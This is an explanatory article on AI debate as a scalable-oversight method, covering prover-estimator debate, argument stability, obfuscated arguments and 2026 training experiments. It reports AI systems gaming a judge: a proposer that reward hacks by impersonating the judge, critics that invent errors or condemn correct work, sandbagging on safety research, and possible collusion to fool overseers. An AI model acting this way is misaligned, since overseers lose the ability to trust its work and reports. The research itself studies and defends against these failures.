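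Even when Alice and Bob have equal knowledge, Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows polynomially with the size of the debate. Buhl and colleagues accept this as a definition of efficiency because it rules out the exponential gap between the players in the factoring debate. The UK AI Security Institute would like a protocol that works with tighter limits on the players' computation.

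### What the new rules leave out

Bob no longer argues; he can only lower a probability, and the judge never hears his reasons. The protocol also lacks cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues warn that this may let an argument use one word in two senses, which a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice. Using a fresh copy of Alice in the last round keeps her evidence consistent across leaves, but it doesn't settle what her words mean higher up the tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that later protocols can restore some of the missing features.

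Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the safety case, asked whether this was because the proof shows only that a small Bob exists. Barnes replied that the main point was instead that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the original physics debates. Solving them requires rejecting obfuscated arguments without also rejecting the honest ones that resemble them, and prover-estimator debate can do this only when the honest prover has a stable argument. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, Irving described the physics debates and said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

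## The stability assumption and its correction in 2026

In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice can count on winning only if small errors in Bob's estimates of her subclaims do little damage to her main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with the number ρ. Scientists who combine many studies often run a similar check, called a sensitivity analysis. They drop one study at a time and see how much the overall result changes. If leaving out one study reverses the conclusion, they have little reason to rely on it.

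### What ρ measures

Suppose Alice divides a claim into q subclaims, and Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the correct answer (1 if the subclaim is true, 0 if it is false). His estimates imply some probability for the main claim. The division is ρ-stable if, for every set of estimates this accurate,

|implied probability of the main claim − correct answer| ≤ ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is the claim that most studies of some question are favourable, when two thirds of them are. Its ρ is 4. Suppose there are 12 studies, eight of them favourable. The claim survives if one of the eight turns out to be unfavourable, because seven is still a majority, but it fails if two do. If Bob's estimates are off by at most 5 points, he gives each of the eight at most a 5% chance of being unfavourable, so on average he expects at most 0.4 of them to be unfavourable (8 × 0.05).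 Since the claim fails only when at least two are, he can give it at most a 20% chance of failing (0.4 / 2), which is four times his maximum error of 5 points. He reaches this limit if he sorts the eight into four pairs and says that each pair has a 5% chance of being unfavourable together, and that this never happens to two pairs at once.

A conjunctive argument does much worse. Suppose all 12 subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one, so a single false subclaim would make it false. Bob can give each subclaim a 5% chance of being false and say that at most one is false, which gives the main claim a 60% chance of being false. In general, a conjunctive argument with q true steps has ρ = q.

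For claims that need a certain number of true subclaims, ρ is the number that are true divided by the number of those that would have to fail:

| What the claim needs | True subclaims out of 12 | Failures that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| A majority | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| A majority | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| A majority | 12 | 6 | 2 |

The same kind of argument can therefore be fairly stable or quite unstable, depending on how close the vote is. Some everyday questions are also unstable. One reader of the 2025 proposal gave the example of whether the world's largest person is a man. If men and women were almost equal in size, a tiny shift in the chance that a random man is larger than a random woman could change the answer from almost certainly no to almost certainly yes.

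### Fewer debates, but a more expensive estimator

Suppose Alice divides claims three times, into 12 subclaims each time. The full tree has 12³ = 1,728 leaves. If one leaf is false and Bob can only guess where it is, he needs on the order of 1,728 plain recursive debates to find it once.

In prover-estimator debate, the error in a dishonest estimate by Bob can shrink by a factor of at most ρ at each level. If every division has ρ = 4, an estimate that is off by 100 points at the top must be off by at least 25 points at the next level, then 6.25, then about 1.6, which is 1/64 of the original error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate that about ρ^d debates, here 4³ = 64, are enough for a useful training signal. This is only a rough guide to how the number of debates grows. If every division is a conjunction of 12 steps, ρ is 12 and the estimate is 1,728 again.

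Alice seems to benefit from offering plenty of evidence, because her conclusion can then survive several mistakes. But more subclaims also make Bob's job harder, because the upper limit on his size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 7 × 10^10 for 12.

Instability also increases the computation Bob needs. The result that Alice answers almost every question correctly requires his remaining error to be small compared with the reward for honesty, which multiplies that computation by ρ^(2(d+1)). With d = 3, this factor is about 65,000 if ρ is 4 and about 430 million if ρ is 12.

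Alice can't always avoid the problem by splitting the studies into smaller groups. Suppose she puts the 12 studies into four groups of three and claims that most groups are mostly favourable. If the groups contain three, three, one and one favourable studies, her claim is false even though eight of the 12 studies are favourable. She could instead claim that at least four of the first six studies are favourable and at least three of the last six. This implies that most of the 12 are favourable, but part of her argument is now a conjunction, which fails if either claim is false.

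### The error in the first proof

The 2025 preprint defined stability differently. Bob gave a probability for the first subclaim, and a random draw decided whether it counted as true. He then gave a probability for the second subclaim given that result, and so on. An argument was stable if small changes to these conditional probabilities had little effect on the main claim.

The main theorem of that preprint was wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the error to this definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became authors of the July 2026 version. The new definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that each subclaim, considered on its own, is true.

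The factoring argument with ten intervals shows how conditional probabilities can cause trouble. Bob knows that exactly one interval contains a factor. In one debate out of ten, the first nine intervals are randomly drawn as empty, so he has to give the tenth a 0% chance of being empty. But the draws carry no information about the real factor, and the tenth interval still has a 90% chance of being empty. Under the 2025 rules, Alice could challenge Bob's conditional estimate. By calling his 0% too low in the last round, she would gain 0.9 points on average, although she had lied about the number. Bob's marginal estimate for the tenth interval is 90% whatever the draws, and she can't gain by challenging it.

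The two definitions also differ in whether they cover subclaims that can fail together. Suppose Alice has 25 sound pieces of evidence, and Bob says there is a 5% chance that all 25 are wrong at once. His marginal estimates are each off by only 5 points. His conditional estimates are much worse, because if the first piece is wrong, he considers the second certain to be wrong too. The 2025 definition covered only small errors in conditional estimates, so it excluded this case.

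The 2026 definition has to include Bob's assertion that the subclaims would all fail together, because nothing later in the debate tests it. Alice can pick only one subclaim for the next round, and there she can expose a 5-point error in Bob's estimate.

Under the new definition, if any combination of answers to the subclaims would overturn the main claim, Bob can give that combination a probability of ε, so ρ is never below 1. Errors can therefore at best stay the same size on the way up the tree, whereas the 2025 theorem had relied on arguments with ρ = 1/2, in which they would shrink by half.

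### Whether independent evidence still helps

The 2025 preprint also included a theorem that Alice could make an argument stable if every human judgement in it had enough independent evidence behind it. The method came from John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Alice replaces each question put to a person with several questions that bear on it and takes the majority answer. She then copies the whole structure at each level and takes a majority again. With five copies per level and three levels, each original question needs 125 pieces of evidence.

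The July 2026 version no longer contains this theorem, and a small example shows that the method does not carry over. An argument with four necessary steps has ρ = 4. Suppose Alice backs each step with three pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough. Bob doubts each piece by 5 percentage points and says that pieces fail in pairs. He can give each step a 7.5% chance of failing, which allows a 30% chance that at least one of the four fails. This is six times his doubt about each piece, so the additional evidence has raised ρ from 4 to 6 and made the argument less stable.

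Backups of this kind cannot lower ρ, because Bob can say that each backup fails exactly when the original does. Writing several proofs has the same weakness. One proof with ten steps has ρ = 10. If Alice gives three such proofs and needs only one to hold, ρ is still 10. If she needs two to hold, ρ is 15.

Independent evidence therefore doesn't always yield stable arguments. A conclusion can still have a low ρ if it depends on the overall weight of many findings and holds by a wide margin, as in the example with 12 studies. The findings don't have to be independent, since the new definition already allows for errors that occur together.

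Independence still matters for whether the conclusion is true. If all 12 studies used the same faulty instrument, most of them could be favourable even though the treatment doesn't work. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* makes a similar point about the 2025 method. Suppose each of 25 pieces of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. The majority is almost never wrong if the errors are independent, but it is wrong 1% of the time if all the pieces depend on one flawed source. Spot-checks of single pieces could not reveal the difference, because the error rate would be 1% in both cases.

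The 2025 preprint had already warned that asking the judge more questions about the evidence is not enough to establish independence. Establishing it also requires knowing how the evidence was produced. A judge might know this for two laboratory measurements, but would find it harder to know for 125 considerations written by a single model.

A mathematician can also create redundancy artificially by rewriting a problem in an algebraic form with many more questions to check. In the discussion of the 2025 proposal, Irving explained that this is why the theorem requires Alice to know the answers to her subclaims. Without this requirement, one could produce any amount of nominal supporting evidence from questions that no debater can answer.

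### Barnes's objection and the reply

Barnes objects that the protocol rejects honest arguments, such as those in the physics debates that looked just like obfuscated ones. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated was already enough to get soundness. An honest argument with 30 steps that must all hold has ρ = 30 if Alice presents them in one division. Bob can then lower confidence in a correct conclusion from 100% to 70% by doubting each step by one percentage point.

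Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that they "require stability only for usefulness, not safety". Soundness holds without stability, and Alice needs only one stable argument for a correct answer. If she knows several arguments, training should push her towards the stable one, because unstable ones earn her less reward on average. But they agree with Barnes that the protocol has to reject even correct arguments if they are unstable, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

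The reply still describes real progress, because prover-estimator debate can accept even a very long argument if it is stable. Pfau thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would be surprised that the problem could be confined to completeness, but Barnes had always seen it as a completeness problem. Barnes also found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation* a little misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract refers to mitigating the problem.

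Barnes thought the remaining problem might be manageable if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. They might be rare because they are hard to build for most false claims, or because honest debaters usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. Barnes thought counterexamples to the second possibility were easy to find, such as Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. But such cases might be uncommon, and the people in the physics debates might have done better with different tactics, such as relying more on independent lines of evidence.

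The corrected definition makes that last suggestion less promising. Adding more lines of evidence does not lower ρ if each line is a chain of necessary steps. The physics debaters would have needed arguments in which several steps could be wrong without changing the conclusion.

The other possibility is a protocol that takes into account which flaws the debaters could have found. In the debate about RSA-2048, they would probably notice a flaw in the primality proof if there were one, but not in the argument about intervals. If a protocol could distinguish these cases, the judge could also trust some long, conjunctive arguments. Barnes noted that this would still leave out anything a model knows but can't support with an argument that people understand.

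Experiments are needed to find out how often correct answers have stable arguments. Pfau suggested one in which debaters read a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses some other theorem. The judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau chose this as a stand-in for research advice, and was not sure what would count as independent evidence there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the theoretical question of whether debate needs stability at all.

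### The blank box in the safety case

Buhl and colleagues needed stability for a step in their argument that a system trained by debate is safe. Developers can't compare the system's answers with the truth; if they could, they would not need debate. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the answers with the output of a hypothetical process, M, which expands every branch of every argument and has a simulated human judge evaluate each leaf. M would take far too much computation to run, but the developers assume it would give correct answers.

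Training never reaches a perfect equilibrium, so debate can only approximate M. The developers therefore have to show that slightly altered versions of M also give true answers on most tasks, which is called the stability claim. Buhl and colleagues left this claim's box blank in their diagram of the evidence for each claim because they did not yet know how to support it.

One suggestion was that developers might replace an unstable M with a stable process, M*, and then show that both give nearly the same answers. The 2025 preprint seemed to offer a way to do this, using majority votes over independent evidence. The 2026 correction removes that method, so developers still lack a way to do this.

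The method would also have made safety depend on a new assumption, that the pieces of evidence didn't share a mistake. If they did, M* would give a stable but wrong answer, and training would reward Alice for repeating it. The 2025 preprint acknowledged this. So the reply that stability matters only for usefulness applies to Alice's original argument, but not to one rewritten to make it stable.

Buhl and colleagues write that the protocol returns no answer to a question without a stable argument, but the published rules require Alice to answer yes or no every time. If her argument for the correct answer is unstable, Bob may be able to keep her reward near zero whichever answer she gives. Training would then give her no reason to prefer the true answer or the false one. Developers would have to identify such questions and discard her answers, but her average reward over many questions does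 not show which ones they are.

Developers can't ignore unstable questions even if they are rare. When ρ and d are both 2, the guarantee that Alice is right more than 95% of the time holds only if at most one question in 800 is unstable. When ρ = 4 and d = 3, the limit falls to about one in 25,600.

Even if this gap were filled, others would remain. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that these safety cases need further assumptions about training and deployment to connect success in debate with honesty. It adds that an honest debater that stays within its task can still disclose private information in the transcript.

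### What a stable critique ladder would need

The same idea suggests two changes to a critique ladder. First, critics could give a probability for each part of the work instead of a single verdict. In the argument with 16 leaves, a critic who knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the flaw would give each leaf about a 94% chance of being true, and add that exactly one is false. A critic who believes the argument is sound would give every leaf 100%. These probabilities let the judge distinguish a critic who has doubts from one who has none.

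The judge still has to find out whether the critic's doubts are justified, and can do this from a record of many arguments but not from one true leaf. Suppose the critic keeps giving leaves a 94% chance of being true, and the judge checks one leaf from each of 47 different arguments. If the critic's estimates were right, all 47 leaves would be true only about 5% of the time. A judge who finds that all 47 are true can conclude that the critic is probably too suspicious.

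Per-part estimates also make the second critic's task clearer, because it can pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low instead of repeating the search. But the second critic needs an incentive to look for errors. If developers subtract its reward for each error from the first critic's reward, the ladder becomes similar to prover-estimator debate. If they reward the two critics separately, they have to make sure that the critics don't gain by agreeing.

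The second change is harder, because the final verdict has to stay about the same even when several estimates are slightly wrong. That is realistic for a critic who rates a summary by averaging scores for its sentences, since small errors in the scores move the average only a little. It's much less realistic when a critic reviews a program with 200 functions for security holes, because an attacker needs only one hole. Here ρ is 200, and an error of half a percentage point in each estimate could move the verdict from certainly safe to certainly unsafe. One bad line also ruins a formal proof, but a computer avoids this problem by checking every line.

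Assigning five critics to each part of a ladder does little to make it more stable if the critics share a blind spot. As with the 25 pieces of evidence, measuring critics one at a time would not reveal the problem. Developers would have to give all five the same planted flaws and count how often all five miss the same one. Suppose each critic misses 10% of flaws. Given 1,000 flaws, five independent critics would almost certainly catch them all between them, while five with the same blind spot would miss about 100.

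## 2026: language models trained or optimised to propose, criticise and debate

In many of the debates researchers staged between language models in 2023 and 2024, the judge could not see the passage being debated, so debaters could help them just by quoting it (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). Irving later wrote that follow-up experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments.

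In 2026 several teams trained models on the outcomes of debates, or imitated training by sampling many arguments and keeping the ones that won. They used questions with known answers so they could measure whether a model that learned to win also became right more often.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou put prover-estimator debate into practice with small models and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover's main claim was that one of the options was correct. In place of a human judge, a stronger model (GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) checked the last subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

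Both players began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 rounds and updated the estimator in every round but the prover only in every fifth, so the prover changed at most 20 times. The estimator's penalty for each subclaim was (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave that the subclaim was true, and y is 1 if the subclaim was true and 0 if it was false. The penalty is 0 for a perfect estimator and 0.25 for one that always answers 50%.

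The estimator did not become reliably calibrated. Its penalty fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou thought that a frozen prover would have done about as well. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims above them, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage.

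Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not just a matter of scale. In their view, a game can reward honesty at equilibrium while gradient training never reaches that equilibrium. They may be right, but their prover barely changed, so the experiment can't show what behaviour the incentives would produce. The limitations they list include small models, shallow trees and weak supervision of how the prover divides claims. The eight-billion-parameter model needed four days for 120 rounds, so they had little room to try anything larger.

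The estimator also learned from the checking model's labels for its subclaims. Developers would not have such labels for questions that nobody can check, so even a success would not have shown whether the debate's own rewards can train a good Bob. Guan and Hou also built no arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. They recommend calibrating the estimator on clean subclaims first, and trying deep trees with hidden flaws only once training is stable.

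### A critic that learned to condemn correct work

In July 2026 another team reported training a proposer and a critic, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, judged whether the proposed solution was valid. The shorter debate gave the critic one turn, and the longer one added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

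The team also trained the proposer without a critic in two ways, rewarding it according to the judge's verdict in one and the correct answers in the other. It expected the first to give the lowest accuracy and the second the highest. With the Llama judge, proposers trained through either kind of debate had accuracy between these two on new problems. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the methods hardly differed, probably because that judge could already tell right from wrong solutions almost perfectly.

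While the proposals improved, the critic learned to attack all of them, correct or not. It told the judge in strong, emotive language that a solution was incomplete or fell short of a proper proof. In the longer debate, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then condemned it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After the first 50 training steps of the longer debate, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the Qwen judge.

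This is the reverse of a false no-flaw report. With p as the chance of a flaw before anyone looks, m as the miss rate and f as the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the weight of a critic's claim that there is a flaw:

P(flaw | flaw claim) = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

If p is 0.3, and m and f are both 0.1, a critic's claim to have found a flaw raises the chance that there is one from 30% to 79% (0.27 divided by 0.34). A critic that claims to find a flaw in every proof has a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 1, so the chance stays at 30% and the judge learns nothing. A complaint that the whole proof is inadequate is also hard to prove false, because it gives the judge no specific line to check.

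The proposer kept improving while the judge got worse because the training algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average for eight debates on the same problem. Suppose four of the eight solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.55, so correct solutions earn 0.35 more than average. If the critic's attacks cut these acceptance rates to 20% and 5%, correct solutions still earn 0.075 more than average. The training signal disappears only when the judge rejects correct and wrong solutions equally often.

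The team blamed the rules, under which the critic gains only when the judge rejects a solution, has no reason to be honest, and always has the last word. One proposed remedy is a large penalty whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. But the judge who was fooled by the critique would presumably also have to decide whether the proposer had shown this. Suppose a successful attack earns one point and the judge believes 80% of invented criticisms. With a penalty of five points for the other 20%, the critic loses an average of 0.2 points per invented criticism. If the judge believes only 75% of criticisms about a real but subtle flaw, the critic loses an average of 0.5 points by raising one. The critic would do better to raise neither kind, so it would again report no flaw when there is one.

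The other proposal is to have both sides make their final statements at the same time. This would stop the critic from saving its attack until nobody can reply, but the critic would still gain nothing by admitting that a solution is correct. The team did not know whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or just subtler failures. Its results came from a single random seed, and it had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the judge-only comparison.

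### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

A proposer can fool the judge too. Reward hacking happens when a model earns reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic makes this harder. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

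The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the test problems by itself and did not learn during training. One model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

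| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The two-point difference is small and rests on three training runs without Bob, four with him and one with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated several attempts at the same question as independent in their statistics, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

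They give more weight to what happened after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with him her accuracy levelled off. This matters for tasks without known answers, where developers can't see the peak and so can't stop training there.

To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

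MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN count the correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN do the same for wrong answers. Suppose Alice solves 70 problems out of 100, and the judge accepts 63 of those answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Her reward is 72% and the MCC is 0.61. If she learns a style that gets the judge to accept 68 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, her reward rises to 92%, but the MCC falls to 0.29. In the real experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without Bob and held up much longer with him.

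In the runs without Bob, Alice used crude tricks. She wrote commentary that impersonated the judge or an imaginary Bob, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained an impersonation. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

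### What happened to Bob's no-flaw reports

Kenton and colleagues gave Bob one of two sets of instructions. Under the first, he was to act as an "honest broker" who names a decisive error if there is one and otherwise reports that he found no material flaw. Under the second, he was to make the strongest case against Alice. If he found no error, he was still not to suggest that her solution was correct, because mistakes are hard to isolate and he might have missed one. Instead, he was to point the judge to the part that most needed checking.

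The second set of instructions treats a failed search much as the theory recommends, but Bob learned the same adversarial behaviour under either set. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding gives Alice most of the reward. The judge therefore came to receive few reports that no flaw had been found, honest or otherwise. Some of Bob's criticisms identified steps that Alice had skipped. Others picked at ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real, and these seldom won him a majority of the votes.

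Bob behaved this well only because the researchers limited his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote at length and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even with the limit, he used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that Alice's solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They suspect that the limit also stops him from explaining some real flaws. This could be a serious problem for subtle errors, since few of them can be explained in 150 words.

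Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept Bob's dishonesty as long as Alice becomes more accurate, because developers would keep only her first answer after training. They compare him to a defence lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. The MATH experiment gives this view some support, since its proposer improved despite a dishonest critic. But the view can't be right if users also rely on the critic's reports after training, as they would with a critique ladder.

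Letting Alice reply to Bob helped when the judge was weak but made no difference with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge's accuracy declined more slowly, and her own accuracy nearly reached the level that debate achieved with the normal judge. Alice also used poor tactics in her replies, writing in capitals and accusing Bob of misconduct.

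Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob had abilities that debate was failing to bring out. They froze Alice and trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy, for him to learn from. So a critic can recognise that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge, which resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between detecting a flaw and explaining it.

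Bob could check Alice's answer by working out his own. Her tricks worked by distracting the judge, not by hiding an error where nobody could find it. Training may also tend to discover such tricks before it discovers obfuscated arguments. When the researchers used only a fifth of their training problems, Alice's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than her mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific. An obfuscated argument has to fit a particular question, so it may appear only when easier tricks have stopped working.

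### Whether the critic needs training too

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied best-of-n, a cheaper substitute for training in which a model writes several solutions and the judge picks the one it scores highest. For each problem, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost roughly $500. The group could then calculate what would happen if the proposer, the critic or both chose their best argument from any number of attempts.

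Suppose there are N solutions, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest. If the proposer draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps the solution with rank r is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and a single draw, each solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance, and the lowest-ranked has almost none. More draws make the proposer more accurate if the judge's scores are good, but more likely to select solutions that fool the judge if the scores are bad.

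The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge on 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, even as the proposer won more often. With a critic, accuracy rose instead, and a reply from the proposer raised it further. Replies also helped on the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the formal proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, giving the proposer more time to think was less effective than adding a debate, but on the proofs it was more effective.

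Choosing the best of ten critiques did not work measurably better than using an ordinary one. If this holds more widely, the competition between two improving debaters, central to the 2018 proposal, may add little beyond a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment calls its result inconclusive. The experiment used few problems, its estimates became noisier as the critic grew more selective, and there was often little room for improvement. The critic also had no private reasoning, so it would list several supposed flaws before it found a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it.

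Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, debates with a critic that did not learn worked about as well as training without a critic, or worse, and they concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The two results may be compatible, because best-of-n can only select from what a model already writes, while training can make a rare trick common, as it did when Alice learned to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic might be good enough against the best of 20 ordinary solutions but fail against a proposer that has adapted to it over a long training run. Arcadia Alignment accepts that its method can't reveal tricks that work across many questions, and suggests that a better critic may matter only after the proposer has learned to beat a fixed one.

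### When a weak judge benefits from a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested, without training any models, whether a critic helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers. The critic could agree with an answer if it found nothing wrong, an honest report that the zero-sum games had discouraged.

Their main measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. It penalises judges who always give the same verdict. If 60.8% of a proposer's answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378. An expanded account of the study, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), covers eight pairings of tasks and models:

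| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Proposer argues alone | Judge sees only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
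| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success in the five pairings where it did clearly better than letting the proposer argue alone. Part of that advantage exists because one-sided argument can mislead a judge. In the gpt-oss mathematics test, the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer as when it saw a debate. Against this stricter answer-only baseline, debate helped in four of the eight pairings, though much less in the one mathematics pairing among them than in the other three.

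Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern by a capability threshold. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to be capable enough to check what the critic writes. They present this as a hypothesis, since the original study had only five pairings. On the code problems, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when the proposer argued alone, but in only 31% when a critic took part. In the rest of its correct verdicts with a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's opinion.

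Capable judges also depended heavily on the critic. In the original study, their scores came within three points of the critic's in every pairing where debate helped. On the code problems with the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The questions that fool a critic are probably harder in general, so the critic's influence doesn't explain the whole drop. But a judge that mostly adopts the critic's verdict will miss flaws about as often as the critic does. The critic and judge came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may miss the same flaws.

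Replies added almost nothing in this study, but they helped in some of Arcadia Alignment's tests and with DeepMind's weakened judge. One likely reason is that Elasky and colleagues had the judge label ordinary answers. The other two teams selected or trained proposers to win, so without help, the judge would wrongly accept more of their answers.

Elasky and colleagues write that the problem of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol, because the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. This reason is unconvincing, since the problem first appeared in debates with many rounds. A better reason is that their critics could find the flaws. On code they could look for an input that makes the program fail, and on the puzzles they could test a proposed rule against the examples. A failing input or an example that breaks the rule gives the judge something specific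 to check.

### Critics that may not try, and flaws that nobody has tested

A critic may also hold back deliberately. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

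Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding the critic for winning. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he at first overlooked obvious errors or conceded to bad mathematics. Later in training he invented errors, and the judge believed him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob, even though she had to learn to ignore instructions to give wrong answers. These instructions were given in a prompt, which is a milder test than using a model that has learned to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can, and that already misaligned models could work together to fool the judge.

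As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dataset or human study built to contain flaws that neither side can locate. The nearest recent test is by Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), who report in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate gave little or no advantage over a lone judge at detecting sabotage in AI safety research. Their test differs because whoever planted the flaws knows where they are.

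A proper test would need arguments whose conclusions are known to be false but whose flaws even the dataset's creators can't find. It would also need sound arguments of the same size and style, so that a judge couldn't do well just by distrusting anything long. McAleese and colleagues partly met the first requirement in 2024 by using programs that failed a test for reasons nobody had located, but those programs were short and not written to deceive. Theorists have meanwhile kept improving the rules of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol that is simpler than prover-estimator debate and has stronger guarantees for the same class of stable arguments.
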